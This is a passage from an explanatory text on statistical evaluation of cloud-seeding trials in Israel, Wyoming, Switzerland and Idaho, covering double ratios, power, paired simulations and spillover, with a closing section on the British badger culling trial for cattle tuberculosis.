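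Testing at the 5 per cent level both halfway through a trial and at the end also raises the risk of a false positive to about 8 per cent. The committee running Israel 4 still wanted the option of stopping after four years, because withholding an effective treatment on half of the suitable days would mean losing water. It required p below 0.001 at the early look and below 0.049 at the end. These thresholds add up to 0.05, so the total risk of a false positive could not exceed 5 per cent.

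After four years the estimated effect of seeding was slightly below zero and very uncertain, so the trial continued. After seven years it was 1.8 per cent, and it would have had to rise to 11.3 per cent with one more winter to reach p = 0.05. Benjamini and colleagues calculated that the chance of this was about 0.3 per cent even if the true effect was 25 per cent, and the Water Authority ended the trial a year early. Stopping a trial because success has become so unlikely doesn't create false positives, but stopping because of a good early result tends to exaggerate the effect, since trials with lucky early results are the most likely to stop early.

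### Two areas that take turns

Even with random assignment, the seeded days in a single trial may be much wetter than the unseeded days for natural reasons. Israel 1 used a crossover design to deal with this. Each day, the experimenters randomly chose either the northern or the central area for seeding and used the other as its comparison. A buffer zone lay between them to limit contamination.

Call the areas A and B. The first step is to calculate a ratio for each:

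R_A = (mean rain in A on days when A was seeded) / (mean rain in A on days when B was seeded)

R_B = (mean rain in B on days when B was seeded) / (mean rain in B on days when A was seeded)

The root double ratio combines them:

root double ratio = √(R_A × R_B).

If the ratios are 1.10 and 1.05, the result is √1.155, or about 1.075, an increase of 7.5 per cent.

If the days on which A was seeded were naturally 20 per cent wetter in both areas, R_A would rise to 1.10 × 1.2 = 1.32 and R_B would fall to 1.05 / 1.2 = 0.875. Their product would still be 1.155, so the extra natural rain would not affect the estimate. It cancels out only to the extent that rain in the two areas rises and falls together. The calculation also averages the effect of seeding across both areas, so if seeding added 15 per cent in one and removed 13 per cent in the other, the root double ratio would be almost exactly 1.

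### A forecast in place of a control area

Israel 4 had a single target area, so a crossover was not possible. Its analysts used the ordinary double ratio instead:

double ratio = (mean target rain on seeded units / mean target rain on unseeded units) / (the same ratio for a covariate).

Israel 2 used rain on the coast, upwind of the seeding aircraft, as the covariate. Israel 4 instead used the rain that a weather model forecast for the target area. The model did not include seeding, so the treatment could not affect its forecast.

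The gain depends on r, the correlation between the covariate and the outcome. If the analyst uses the covariate to predict each day's rain with a straight line and studies only the prediction errors, the variance that remains is

(1 − r²) × the original variance.

During Israel 4, rain in the main target area had a correlation of 0.65 with coastal rain and 0.85 with the forecasts. Coastal rain would therefore have left 1 − 0.65² = 58 per cent of the variance unexplained, and the forecasts 28 per cent. Because the number of units needed is proportional to the unexplained variance, a trial using the forecasts needs about half as many units as one using the coastal gauges.

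These figures assume that the outcome is predicted from the covariate with a straight line. A double ratio divides the outcome by the covariate instead, which is simpler but less efficient. If the two vary by the same proportion, about 2(1 − r) of the variance remains, which is 70 per cent for the coastal gauges and 30 per cent for the forecasts. With a correlation below 0.5, dividing would make the estimate noisier than using no covariate.

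Nearly all of the difference in rainfall between seeded and unseeded units in Israel 4 was due to the weather on the days randomly assigned to each group. Seeded units averaged 15.77 mm of rain and unseeded units 13.27 mm, a ratio of 1.19, but the model had forecast 11.90 mm and 10.21 mm, a ratio of 1.17. Dividing the first ratio by the second leaves about 1.02, or 1.018 in the published analysis.

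The forecasts were also about 12 per cent too low on average. This error affects seeded and unseeded units equally, so it cancels when the two groups are compared. It would not cancel if the forecasts were too low only on certain kinds of day and one group had more of those days by chance.

The planners first intended to use coastal rain as the covariate, and then forecasts from one weather model. After the trial began, they switched to another model because its forecasts correlated better with rain on the unseeded days. That criterion does not obviously favour either result, but choosing the covariate before opening the first envelope would have left less room for the kind of dispute caused by the choice of coastal gauges in Israel 2.

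### Was Israel 1 a lucky draw?

For years many people regarded the first two Israeli trials as the best evidence that seeding increases rain. *A New Look at the Israeli Cloud Seeding Experiments* (Rangno and Hobbs, 1995) argued that neither trial had shown a real effect.

In Israel 1 they found apparent increases in rainfall in the central target area, but also in the buffer zone, in parts of Lebanon, Syria and Jordan, and on the coast only a few kilometres downwind of the seeding. An increase so close to the aircraft is suspicious because seeded ice needs time to grow and fall. They also noted that the aircraft had done relatively little seeding. They concluded that, by chance, the days assigned to seeding were naturally wetter across the region.

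Calling the result lucky adds nothing to the p-value, which already gives the probability of such a lucky draw if seeding does nothing, here 0.9 per cent. The National Academies made this point in their summary of the dispute, reporting that the probability of a false positive turned out to equal the significance level. Evidence from other places is a stronger objection because it concerns the draw that actually happened. If places that seeding could not have affected were also much wetter on the relevant days, some of the increase in the target area was probably natural. This objection is weakened by the fact that critics who search many places after a trial will find some odd patterns by chance.

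Nobody can now repeat the analysis. *Reply to comment by Ben-Zvi et al* (Levin, Halfon and Alpert, 2011) quotes an earlier investigation that asked for the original rainfall data and learned that they were on old computer tapes and might be impossible to recover. A good design produced a small p-value, but a regional pattern counts against that result, and there is no way to calculate how much weight the pattern should get.

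### The choice of analysis in Israel 2

According to Levin and colleagues, both sides agree that the planners of Israel 2 designed it as a crossover to confirm Israel 1. However, the published result of 13 per cent came from comparing the northern area alone with gauges on the coast.

The full crossover came later. Gabriel and Rosenfeld (1990), in *The second Israeli rainfall stimulation experiment*, found that the apparent increase in the north came with an equally strong apparent decrease in the southern target area, which lay in central Israel. Levin and colleagues put each at about 15 per cent, which gives a root double ratio of

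√(1.15 × 0.85) = 0.99,

so the planned analysis shows no effect. The same two numbers indicate how unbalanced the draw would have to be to explain everything. If seeding has the same effect in both areas, the days with seeding in the north must have been naturally wetter by a factor of √(1.15 / 0.85) = 1.16. An imbalance of 16 per cent is large but not extraordinary. In Israel 4, the forecasts alone differed by 17 per cent between seeded and unseeded units.

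Gabriel and Rosenfeld could not tell which of three explanations was right. Seeding might have increased rain in the north and reduced it in the south. It might have increased rain in the north, while the southern decrease was due to chance. Or the northern increase and the southern decrease might both have been due to chance.

Weather records provide evidence that the draw was unbalanced. Levin, Halfon and Alpert (2010), in *Reassessment of rain enhancement experiments and operations in Israel including synoptic considerations*, classified the rainy days of Israel 2 by the pressure systems that produced them. Deep low-pressure systems were present on 41 per cent of the days with seeding in the north and 28 per cent of the others. These systems bring strong westerly winds, which carry rain clouds farther inland and increase rain over the hills more than on the coast. Comparison with the coastal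 gauges can't correct for this uneven increase, because a double ratio removes only changes that affect both places in the same proportion.

They then applied the same calculation to central Israel, about 100 km to the south. In the north, the target area had 41 per cent more rain on seeded days and the coast 25 per cent more, a double ratio of 1.13. On the same days in central Israel, inland areas had 30 per cent more and the coast 13 per cent more, a ratio of 1.15. Central Israel was not seeded on those days, yet it showed the same apparent effect. The comparison is flawed because aircraft seeded central Israel on the other days. If that seeding reduced inland rain relative to the coast, it would produce a high ratio by itself. Levin and colleagues rely on earlier work that found no benefit from seeding there, but that finding does not rule out a reduction in inland rain.

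Rangno and Hobbs report that the researchers selected the coastal control gauges after the trial had begun, and that these gauges stood in a small area with unusually little extra rain on seeded days. Most of Israel, Lebanon and Jordan had much more. Dividing by this low number raised the double ratio, and almost no other control stations would have given a statistically significant result in the north. Even without this problem, the northern p-value of 0.028 narrowly misses the 0.025 threshold that an analyst should require when testing each of two areas separately.

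The defenders accept that the weather was unbalanced, but *Comment on "Reassessment of rain experiments and operations in Israel"*, by Ben-Zvi, Rosenfeld and Givati, cites work from 1992 which found that this accounted for only part of the result. Levin and colleagues describe the argument as attributing about 5 of the 13 percentage points to the weather and 8 to seeding. They reply that the same reasoning would attribute about 6 of the 15 points lost in the south to the weather, leaving a 9 per cent loss caused by seeding. Israel 3 later seeded the south for about 20 winters and found no effect in either direction.

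Another possible defence is that clouds in the two areas differ. Rosenfeld and a colleague proposed that desert dust already supplies southern clouds with ice-forming particles, so adding silver iodide has no effect. This would be a good reason to analyse the areas separately, and it fits the results of Israel 3. But it does not explain a 15 per cent decrease in the south. Even on this account, the draw must have been unbalanced, and an imbalance that lowered the southern figure would have raised the northern one.

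The critics therefore have the better case on Israel 2, mainly because the analysis its planners intended found no effect. Seeding could still have increased rain in the north by several per cent, but the trial cannot serve its purpose of confirming Israel 1.

### Could pollution or a changed climate explain the later result?

If the early effects were real, something must have reduced them by the time of Israel 4. One proposed cause is air pollution. Small particles from cities and industry make cloud droplets smaller and more numerous, so the droplets merge into rain more slowly. Amir Givati and Daniel Rosenfeld, who both later helped run Israel 4, reported that rain over Israel's hills had declined relative to rain on the coast, and argued that seeding had partly offset the loss.

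Others disputed the decline, and the argument about which gauges to use is still open. Alpert, Halfon and Levin (2008), in *Does air pollution really suppress precipitation in Israel?*, repeated the analysis over about 50 years with the original gauges and some others, and concluded that the apparent decline depended on the choice of gauges. Givati and Rosenfeld (2009), in *Comments on "Does air pollution really suppress precipitation in Israel?"*, answered that an objective rule for selecting gauges reproduced their result. Alpert, Halfon and Levin (2009), in *Reply*, noted that the new analysis gave different results for central Israel depending on how closely the gauges had to correlate with one another.

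The timing is evidence against pollution as the reason the Israel 2 effect disappeared. Levin and colleagues point out that the ratio of inland to coastal rain on seeded days fell sharply between 1975 and 1978, as soon as the trial ended and routine seeding began. A drop that sudden fits the end of a lucky series of days better than it fits pollution, which builds up gradually.

Pollution is an even less convincing explanation for the result of Israel 4. It affected seeded and unseeded days alike, so it could not bias the comparison between them. It could only have changed how well seeding worked, and on the defenders' own account it should have helped. Freud, Koussevitzky and colleagues flew through Israeli clouds before the trial and reported their findings in *Cloud microphysical background for the Israel-4 cloud seeding experiment* (2015). They found that near the coast, sea spray seeds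 the clouds naturally and rain forms efficiently. Farther inland, where there is less spray and more small particles, rain forms more slowly and seeding has its best chance of working. More pollution should have slowed natural rain further and given seeding more opportunity to increase rainfall.

A change in climate is harder to judge because nobody can seed the storms of the 1960s again. The trials also differed in flight routes, target areas and use of ground generators, any of which might have changed the effect.

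The difference between Israel 2 and Israel 4 may, however, be due to chance. The p-value of Israel 2 implies a standard error of about 6 percentage points, and Israel 4 had one of about 7. The two results differ by 11 points, with a standard error of √(6² + 7²), or about 9. If seeding had the same effect in both trials, chance would still produce a difference at least that large about a quarter of the time. The interval from Israel 4 extends up to 16 per cent, so it includes both earlier estimates. The trials do not establish that the effect of seeding changed, though pollution and climate are possible reasons if it did.

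### What the null result leaves possible

The planners of Israel 4 estimated that about 300 units would give 80 per cent power to detect a 20 per cent increase in rain. They expected 35 to 40 units a year. Several dry winters and a grounded aircraft reduced the total to 206 over seven years.

The number of units needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect. Detecting a 5 per cent effect instead of a 20 per cent one therefore takes (20 / 5)² = 16 times as many units, or about 4,800. At 35 to 40 units a year, the trial would last 120 to 137 years. Calculating with logarithms, because the effect is a ratio rather than a difference, gives about 14 times as many units, which would still take more than a century.

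Israel 4 was more precise than the plan required. With a standard error of 0.07 and a one-sided test, it had 80 per cent power to detect an increase of about 19 per cent, despite having only two-thirds of the planned units. Based on that precision, detecting a 5 per cent increase would take about 2,600 units, or about 90 winters at the trial's actual rate of about 29 units a year.

| True increase in rain | Chance that a trial as precise as Israel 4 gives p below 0.05 |
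|---|---|
| 5% | 17% |
| 10% | 39% |
| 19% | 80% |

The trial could therefore easily have missed a useful effect. It makes increases much above 16 per cent and decreases much greater than 11 per cent implausible. Between those limits it gives some support to small effects over large ones, but it cannot distinguish a 5 per cent increase from zero. The Water Authority did not need that distinction to decide whether the expected extra water justified the cost of seeding, because the estimated increase of 1.8 per cent was too low to justify it.

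The result also applies only to seeding as the Israelis carried it out. An aircraft flying up and down a fixed route treats only a small fraction of the clouds that pass, and Benjamini and colleagues also mention delays when one aircraft replaced another. Seeding could therefore have worked well on the clouds it reached and still added little to total rainfall.

Improving the forecasts would help more than running the trial for longer. If the correlation between forecast and actual rain rose from 0.85 to 0.95, the variance left in the double ratio would fall by about two-thirds, and so would the number of units needed to detect a 5 per cent increase. The trial would then take about 30 winters.

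## Tracing the mechanism and simulating the untreated case

A trial as precise as Israel 4 would need about 90 winters to detect a 5 per cent increase in rain. When an effect is that small, evaluators can still trace the treatment step by step, because the early changes are often large. Silver iodide can raise the number of ice crystals in a cloud from almost none to hundreds per litre, even if it adds only a few per cent to the snow on the ground. Evaluators can also simulate the same storm with and without seeding, using the unseeded run as a substitute for the missing Y(0).

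Measurements of the steps in the mechanism show that seeding can work, but they cover too few storms to give the total effect. A simulation can cover every storm but may describe the steps wrongly. Geerts and Rauber recommend combining the two methods for winter clouds over mountains, because most randomised trials there would cost too much and take too long. The Wyoming project used both a trial and simulations, and the effect of 15 to 20 per cent it had planned for proved far too optimistic.

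### The Wyoming trial

The project ran from 2008 to 2013 over two neighbouring mountain ranges, the Medicine Bow and the Sierra Madre. Roy Rasmussen and colleagues published its main evaluation in 2018. Generators on the ground released the silver iodide. The experimental unit was a four-hour period of suitable weather. The trial was a crossover, like Israel 1, in which researchers randomly chose one range to seed in each period.

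The crews completed 154 units, of which 118 passed the data checks. The analysts did not know which range the crews had seeded, so they could not favour seeding, even unconsciously, when judging doubtful gauge readings. Losing 36 units still multiplied the standard error by √(154/118), an increase of about 14 per cent.

The main test used the root regression ratio, which combines the crossover with a covariate. For each range, the analysts predicted snowfall at the target gauges from snowfall at other gauges, which the seeding was not supposed to affect. Call the ranges A and B. For range A,

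regression ratio = (mean snow when A was seeded / mean snow when B was seeded) / (the same ratio for the predicted snow).

The ratio for B has the same form, with the roles of A and B exchanged. Then

root regression ratio = √(regression ratio for A × regression ratio for B).

Suppose range A had 10 per cent more snow in its seeded periods than in the others, and the predictions for its seeded periods were 6 per cent higher. Its regression ratio is 1.10 / 1.06 = 1.038. Suppose range B had 2 per cent less snow in its seeded periods, and the predictions were 4 per cent lower. Its ratio is 0.98 / 0.96 = 1.021. The root regression ratio is √(1.038 × 1.021), or about 1.03.

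Those inputs are invented, but the real result was also about 1.03, an apparent gain of 3 per cent, with p = 0.28. This result would be unsurprising whether seeding did nothing or added 5 per cent. The project collected just under 20 usable units a year. Geerts and Rauber say it needed at least 1,000, which would have taken over 50 winters at that rate. A similar trial in Australia's Snowy Mountains collected 107 cases in five winters and also found an increase that was not statistically significant.

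### Simulating each storm twice

Rasmussen and colleagues then simulated the project's cases. A weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes and calculates, in short time steps, how air, heat and water move between them. Droplets and ice crystals are far smaller than a box, so the model represents them with simplified formulas called parameterisations. The team used WRF, a common weather model, with an added module that calculates how droplets take up silver iodide particles, when those droplets freeze, and how the resulting snow falls.

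The team simulated each case with a pair of runs that used the same starting weather and formulas, and included seeding in only one of them. The difference in snowfall within a pair is the model's estimate of Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody knows the starting weather exactly, and modellers disagree about some of the formulas, so the team varied both across a collection of pairs, called an ensemble. The mean gain was 5 per cent, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 3 to 7 per cent. A 95 per cent interval would be wider.

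The 5 per cent applies only to snow from seeded clouds. About 30 per cent of the annual precipitation over the two ranges came from clouds that met the seeding criteria, so a programme that seeded all of them would add

0.30 × 5% = 1.5%

to the annual total. The middle half of the estimates becomes 0.9 to 2.1 per cent. Operators often argue that even a 1 per cent increase pays for the seeding. Geerts and Rauber answer that this depends on the market, and that some of the extra snow evaporates or waters forests before it can reach a reservoir.

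### Why one pair of runs is not enough

Weather is chaotic, so two almost identical starting states eventually lead to quite different weather. Edward Lorenz, who sat on Stormfury's advisory panel, studied this by simulating families of flows whose members started from slightly different states and then developed freely (Durran and Weyn, 2016). He also considered whether a disturbance as small as the beat of a seagull's wings could matter.

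Two simulations of the same week will therefore drift apart after almost any change to one of them. The software makes this worse. *The Effects of Numerical Noise on Perturbation Experiments* (Ancell, 2017) reports that changing a WRF run creates tiny numerical errors that spread sideways much faster than any real physical process. These errors probably do no harm in dry weather, but they can grow where the model produces convection (rising columns of warm, moist air) or precipitation. A seeded run may then have more rain than the unseeded run in a distant valley that the silver iodide could not have reached yet. *The Issue of Chaos Seeding within Experiments* (Ancell, Bogusz and colleagues, 2018) raises the same problem for simulations of accidental effects on the weather, such as those of irrigation.

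Suppose that seeding adds an average of 0.1 mm to a distant district's rain the following week, and that chaos makes paired runs differ there with a standard deviation of 5 mm. A single pair might show a gain of 6 mm or a loss of 4 mm, and neither would say anything about the average effect. With n independent pairs, the standard error of the mean difference is

5 / √n mm.

Reducing the standard error to 0.05 mm, half the size of the effect, would take 10,000 pairs of runs. Near the seeding site in the first few hours, the runs have had little time to diverge. If chaos contributes a standard deviation of only 0.1 mm there, four pairs give the same standard error. So paired simulation is much better suited to Wyoming's four-hour periods than to the weather a week later.

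Modellers can measure the drift by running pairs of unseeded simulations, with one starting a millionth of a degree warmer in a single grid box. The differences between the two runs show how large an apparent effect chaos produces by itself. These pairs serve the same purpose as the flights into unseeded hurricanes.

Chaos also makes it harder to assign blame. If a flood follows ten days after a seeding flight, the weather that day would probably have been different in detail without the flight, or if the aircraft had flown without silver iodide. An evaluator can still estimate whether seeding changes the probability of a flood. If 52 of 1,000 seeded runs and 50 of 1,000 unseeded runs contain a flood, the difference is not evidence of an effect, because chance alone would typically make the two counts differ by about 10.

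### The assumption every pair shares

The Wyoming ensemble varied the starting weather and the model's general physics, but every pair relied on the code describing the effects of seeding correctly. If the seeding module produced twice as much extra snow as real seeding does, the ensemble would still give a mean gain of 5 per cent, with a middle half of 3 to 7 per cent, when the true figures were 2.5 per cent and 1.5 to 3.5 per cent. Adding more pairs would make the estimate look more precise without correcting the error. Similarly, a simulation that put plenty of supercooled water into hurricanes could have shown Stormfury's seeding working every time.

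The 5 per cent figure is best read as a calculation of what seeding should do if the model's physics is right. It is still useful, because the module rests partly on laboratory work and the simulation could have shown no gain, for example if the silver iodide had missed the clouds. But confidence in the figure has to come from observations of the separate steps.

| What the simulation has to get right | Observations that can check it |
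|---|---|
| The cloud contains supercooled water | Microwave sensors on the ground, instruments on aircraft |
| The silver iodide reaches that water | Particle or tracer measurements downwind |
| A certain share of the particles forms ice | Counts of ice crystals and unfrozen particles in the same air |
| The crystals grow and use up droplets at a certain rate | Crystal sizes and droplet counts some minutes later |
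| The extra snow lands in the target area | Radar, snow gauges, chemical tests of the snow |

The first check is difficult because a microwave sensor measures the total liquid water above it but not its height, and the droplets are too small for weather radar to detect. Geerts and Rauber say that different parameterisations give very different amounts of supercooled water, partly because modellers usually test them against precipitation, which is much easier to measure. They want seeding programmes to measure supercooled water routinely, in all kinds of weather.

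Part of the evidence on the second step is a simulation of silver iodide from five generators in Wyoming's Medicine Bow Mountains, described in *Wintertime Orographic Cloud Seeding* (Rauber, Geerts and colleagues, 2019). It used grid boxes 100 metres wide and matched measurements from the air and the ground to within 50 per cent. Simulations with boxes about 2 km wide strongly underestimated how far the particles spread upwards, so simulated silver iodide might not reach clouds that it would reach in reality. However, air moves differently when there is cloud, and crews have measured plumes from ground generators only in clear skies because research aircraft cannot safely fly through cloud close to mountain peaks.

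Chemical tests can show whether silver iodide formed any of the snow that reached the ground. Silver in the snow is not enough to prove this, since falling snow also sweeps up particles that never formed ice. Researchers in California and Australia therefore also released indium oxide, whose particles travel in much the same way but do not make droplets freeze. If the snow had merely swept up both substances, it would have contained them in about the proportions released. Rauber and colleagues report that the ratio of silver to indium showed that silver iodide had entered the snow by forming ice crystals. The ratio could not show how much more snow fell, because some of the water in those crystals might have fallen as snow anyway.

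### Counting ice in Swiss clouds

CLOUDLAB, a project at ETH Zurich, examined how the ice formed and grew. In three winters between 2022 and 2024, its researchers ran 78 seeding experiments in low clouds over the Swiss village of Eriswil. A drone flew into supercooled cloud one to three kilometres upwind of the instruments and burned a flare containing silver iodide for about five minutes. Ground radars and instruments hanging from a tethered balloon then measured the cloud as the seeded patch drifted past.

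Ramelli, Henneberger and colleagues (2024), in *Repurposing weather modification for cloud research showcased by ice crystal growth*, chose persistent, uniform cloud layers, so the cloud before and after the seeded patch gave a good idea of what the patch would have been like without seeding. They found that the cloud returned to its earlier state once the patch had passed.

Miller, Fuchs and colleagues (2025), in *Quantified ice-nucleating ability of AgI-containing seeding particles in natural clouds*, describe one experiment in detail. On 25 January 2023 the drone seeded cloud at −5.5 °C, 2.5 km upwind. The radar echo began to strengthen 7.1 minutes later, as expected from the wind speed, and grew up to about 500 times as strong. At the balloon, the number of particles rose from about 150 to as many as 800 per cubic centimetre. Ice crystals rose from practically none to a peak of 750 per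 litre, or 3,200 after a correction for crystals that had stuck together. There was more ice where there were more seeding particles (a correlation of 0.86), and the number of droplets fell as the ice grew. A natural change in the cloud is very unlikely to match the timing and shape of the plume so closely.

The team could then calculate a quantity that earlier field experiments had not measured:

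share of particles that formed ice = ice crystals / (ice crystals + unfrozen seeding particles).

Across 16 experiments, the median share ranged from 0.07 to 1.63 per cent, a 23-fold difference. A simulation that used one fixed share for all these clouds would be badly wrong for some of them.

Colder clouds tended to have higher shares, as laboratory work predicts, but the pattern was weak (p = 0.125). Crystals took longer to reach the balloon in some experiments than in others, and on longer journeys more of the large clumps may have fallen out of the air before the instruments could count them. The colder experiments happened to have longer journeys, which would hide part of the effect of temperature. Allowing for travel time made the pattern clearer (p = 0.014), although the experiments with the shortest and longest journeys strongly influenced the results.

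The 16 experiments are not a representative sample of the 78 either, because the balloon was not available for every experiment, its images took a lot of work to process, and the team started with the experiments that had the strongest radar signals. Typical shares may therefore be lower than the published ones. A random sample would be more useful for improving a seeding module than the most successful experiments.

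CLOUDLAB has also compared simulations with measurements. In *Evaluating the Wegener–Bergeron–Findeisen process in ICON in large-eddy mode*, Omanovic, Ferrachat and colleagues (2024) simulated five experiments with and without seeding in ICON, a different weather model from the one used for Wyoming. The simulations usually produced about the right number of ice crystals. But the droplets in the real clouds disappeared quickly, sometimes completely, and those in the model did not. To get a similar loss, the researchers had to add an exaggerated number of crystals. They also had to simulate three of the experiments in the next day's weather and at a lower height, because the model had the wrong temperature on the actual day.

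Omanovic, Ferrachat and colleagues (2024) found in a follow-up, *Chasing ice crystals*, that simulated crystals grew at about the observed rate only after the team increased the uptake of vapour by a factor of up to three. A model can therefore get the number of crystals right and their growth wrong, so checking one step does not validate the next. These findings do not show that Wyoming's 5 per cent is too low, because ICON uses different code and faster growth would also affect the natural snow in both runs of a pair.

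The air can react to seeding too. Zhang, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Latent heat feedbacks and the self-lofting of seeded ice plumes*, simulated a CLOUDLAB experiment 20 times, varying the vertical wind at the moment of seeding. Patches of ice that started in sinking air first moved down, and some of their ice turned back into vapour near the bottom of the cloud. But the growing crystals released heat, which made the patches buoyant, and eventually even these rose. The researchers checked the simulated ice and water against the balloon's measurements, but instruments near a fixed point cannot follow a patch as it rises and falls, so the explanation for the movement still depends mainly on the model. If that explanation is correct, the air's reaction is part of seeding's effect, and a simulation that left out the heat would keep the ice at the wrong height.

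### Snow on the radar in Idaho

The Swiss experiments followed the ice for only a few minutes, but SNOWIE, a 2017 research project in the mountains of Idaho, traced the effect of seeding to snow on the ground. The researchers worked with Idaho Power, an electricity company that was already seeding clouds to get more water for its hydroelectric plants. In three cases, lines of stronger radar echo appeared downwind of the seeding aircraft, in a pattern that matched its track.

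Very little snow was falling naturally in these three cases, so Y(0) was close to zero and almost all the snow in the lines could be attributed to seeding. From the radar echoes, researchers estimated that 20 minutes of seeding had produced about 120,000 cubic metres of water in one case, and that 24 minutes had produced about 340,000 in another. Spread over 1,000 square kilometres, those amounts would be 0.12 and 0.34 mm. The estimates are uncertain because the radar did not observe everything and echo strength can't be converted precisely to snowfall. But together with the aircraft's measurements inside the clouds, the lines are strong evidence that seeding can produce snow that reaches the ground.

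Multiplying these amounts by the number of seeding flights in a winter would be a mistake. SNOWIE examined 18 cases of seeding from aircraft, and the effect was clear in three, partly because so little natural snow fell. In many of the others, natural snow fell during the seeding and could have hidden the effect. If the three clear cases gained an average of 230,000 cubic metres and the other 15 gained nothing, the average over all 18 would be only about 38,000. If the other 15 gained just as much, the average would be 230,000. The radar lines do not show which is closer to the truth. Clouds that already produce plenty of ice may have little supercooled water left for seeding to use, though some may still have a lot.

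A percentage is even less informative, because when almost no snow falls naturally, a small amount of extra snow can be an increase of several hundred per cent yet add very little to the winter's total. SNOWIE also studied only one area. Clouds near a coast, for example, tend to contain more supercooled water and may respond more strongly to seeding.

Commercial operators now publish similar estimates. In August 2026 the seeding company Rainmaker flew seven drone missions over Alaska's Kenai Peninsula. Rainmaker's *Validation Report* gives a total of 45 to 65 acre-feet of new precipitation, or about 56,000 to 80,000 cubic metres, from seven seeding signatures on the radar. Natural precipitation was falling and gradually weakening, whereas the three SNOWIE cases had almost none. The estimate therefore depends on how much would have fallen in the same places without seeding, which is harder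 to judge under these conditions. It also covers only one three-hour operation.

A seasonal total requires simulating every seeded storm, including those in which the effect is invisible, and this is becoming practical. In one of the three clear SNOWIE cases, a simulation with grid boxes 100 metres wide reproduced the approximate amount and location of the extra snow. A version with boxes of about 1 km gave a similar result with much less computation, and modellers could run it for a whole winter. The researchers had to adjust the wind in the starting data before the simulation matched the natural cloud. Geerts and Rauber expect errors of that kind to matter less over a season, because they differ from storm to storm and partly cancel out. An error in how the model represents seeding would affect every storm, so it would not cancel out.

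## Effects that spread, persist or are undone

In a paired simulation, nothing in the seeded run can affect the unseeded one. Field trials lack this protection because the same air or animals move between the treated area and its comparison. Israel 1 and the Wyoming trial therefore relied on the assumption that treating one area did not affect the other. Statisticians call this assumption "no interference".

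### Spillover in a two-area crossover

Suppose that seeding multiplies the rain in the seeded area by 1 + d and the rain in the other area by 1 + s, where d is the direct effect and s is the spillover. In a crossover, each area's ratio is then (1 + d) / (1 + s), and so is the figure that combines them:

root double ratio = (1 + d) / (1 + s).

If seeding has no effect on rain in the seeded area but cuts rain in the other area by 5 per cent, the result is 1 / 0.95 = 1.053. The trial would show a gain of 5.3 per cent even though seeding only reduced rain. If seeding adds 5 per cent in both areas, the result is exactly 1 and the trial would show no benefit.

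The crossover data cannot separate d from s, because crews seed one of the areas on every day of the trial. Adding days when they seed neither area would solve this. If those days make up a third of the trial, each comparison uses two-thirds of the data, and its standard error rises by about 22 per cent.

### Culling badgers to protect cattle

Bovine tuberculosis is a bacterial disease of cattle that badgers also carry. Between 1998 and 2005, Britain's Randomised Badger Culling Trial tested whether killing badgers would reduce the disease. The scientists chose 30 areas of about 100 square kilometres in parts of England with a lot of cattle tuberculosis, grouped them into ten "triplets", and randomly assigned the treatments within each triplet (Mills, Woodroffe and Donnelly, 2024, *An extensive re-evaluation of evidence and analyses of the Randomised Badger Culling Trial*).

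In one area, crews killed as many badgers as they could and repeated the cull about once a year (proactive culling). In another, they culled locally and only after tuberculosis had appeared in a herd (reactive culling). In the third, staff surveyed the badgers but killed none. The boundaries of any two trial areas were at least 3 km apart. The main outcome was the number of confirmed "herd breakdowns", outbreaks in which a post-mortem or laboratory culture confirmed the disease in at least one animal.

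The original analysis estimated that, by September 2005, proactive culling had reduced confirmed breakdowns inside the culled areas by 18.7 per cent (95 per cent interval 6.2 to 29.4). The companion paper by Mills and colleagues gives an increase of 28.8 per cent (5.0 to 57.9) on unculled land up to 2 km outside, compared with similar land around the survey-only areas. *Assessing the effects of the first 2 years of industry-led badger culling* reports that, with more data, the estimates became a reduction of 23.2 per cent inside (12.4 to 32.7) and an increase of 24.5 per cent outside (from a decrease of 0.6 to an increase of 56.0).

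If the first pair of estimates is taken at face value, comparing the culled areas with the farms next door would have given a ratio of 0.813 / 1.288 = 0.63, an apparent reduction of 37 per cent. That is about twice the estimated benefit, because about half of the apparent reduction comes from harm to the neighbouring farms.

The proposed explanation is that culling disrupts badgers' social groups, so the survivors range more widely, mix more and meet more cattle. Field studies found wider ranging, more infection among badgers and more herds within reach of each infected badger. The benefit inside the culled areas also grew with distance from the boundary, as expected if badgers moved across it. The harm outside faded with repeated culls, perhaps because few badgers were left to move. These findings support the explanation only indirectly, because nobody randomised how far badgers ranged.

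The size of the culled area matters because larger areas have less edge for their size. A 2 km ring around a circular area of 100 square kilometres covers about 83 square kilometres. If herds are evenly spread and equally at risk, the first pair of estimates implies about 3 per cent more breakdowns in the area and ring together. For an area of 300 square kilometres, the same estimates imply about 4 per cent fewer. *Coupling models of cattle and farms with models of badgers* (2015) cites analyses in which an overall reduction was highly likely only if the culled area covered at least 141 square kilometres.

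Reactive culling had worse results. An interim analysis in 2003 found more breakdowns in the reactive areas than in the survey-only ones, and the government stopped that part of the trial. The same explanation would fit, since a small cull disturbs many badgers but removes few. *The Effect of Badger Culling on Breakdown Prolongation and Recurrence* also found that breakdowns in the reactive areas had 1.7 times the odds of being prolonged (1.1 to 2.4) while culling continued, but found no difference afterwards. However, stopping a trial early for harm tends to exaggerate the estimated effect, as stopping early for success does.

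### Twenty results and a disputed model

Leaving out the reactive areas, ten triplets give only 20 results. Torgerson, Hartnack and colleagues (2024), in *Absence of effects of widespread badger culling on tuberculosis in cattle*, object that the original model fits 13 adjustable parameters to them. They also criticise its treatment of herd numbers. The model assumes that

breakdowns ∝ (number of herds)^β

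and estimates β from the data. If β is 1, an area with twice as many herds has twice as many breakdowns, other things being equal. The estimate was 0.05, which means that doubling the herds adds about 3.5 per cent. When Torgerson and colleagues fixed β at 1 and allowed for extra variation between areas, the estimated benefit shrank and its interval included zero.

Mills and colleagues answered that fixing β is itself a strong assumption. They fitted a range of models and put the probability of a benefit inside the culled areas at 91 to 99.5 per cent. Torgerson, Hartnack and colleagues (2025), in *Randomised Badger Culling Trial*, replied that five of the eight models behind those probabilities contained errors, as did five of the eight for the neighbouring land. The code for one of the neighbouring-land models left out the correction for herd numbers, and adding it cut the estimated increase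 in breakdowns from 26.6 to 9.7 per cent.

Godfray, Hewinson and colleagues (2025), a panel that the government had asked to update its review of the disease, then made their own analysis in *Bovine TB strategy review update*. They agreed that breakdown rates were a more natural outcome than counts. They modelled the odds that a herd would have a breakdown, relative to the odds before the trial, and found a reduction of 17.5 per cent. They called this weaker evidence than the first analyses had suggested. Their model allows each herd at most one breakdown, although a herd can have several over the years.

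| Analysis of confirmed breakdowns | Inside culled areas | Up to 2 km outside |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | −18.7% (−29.4 to −6.2) | +28.8% (+5.0 to +57.9) |
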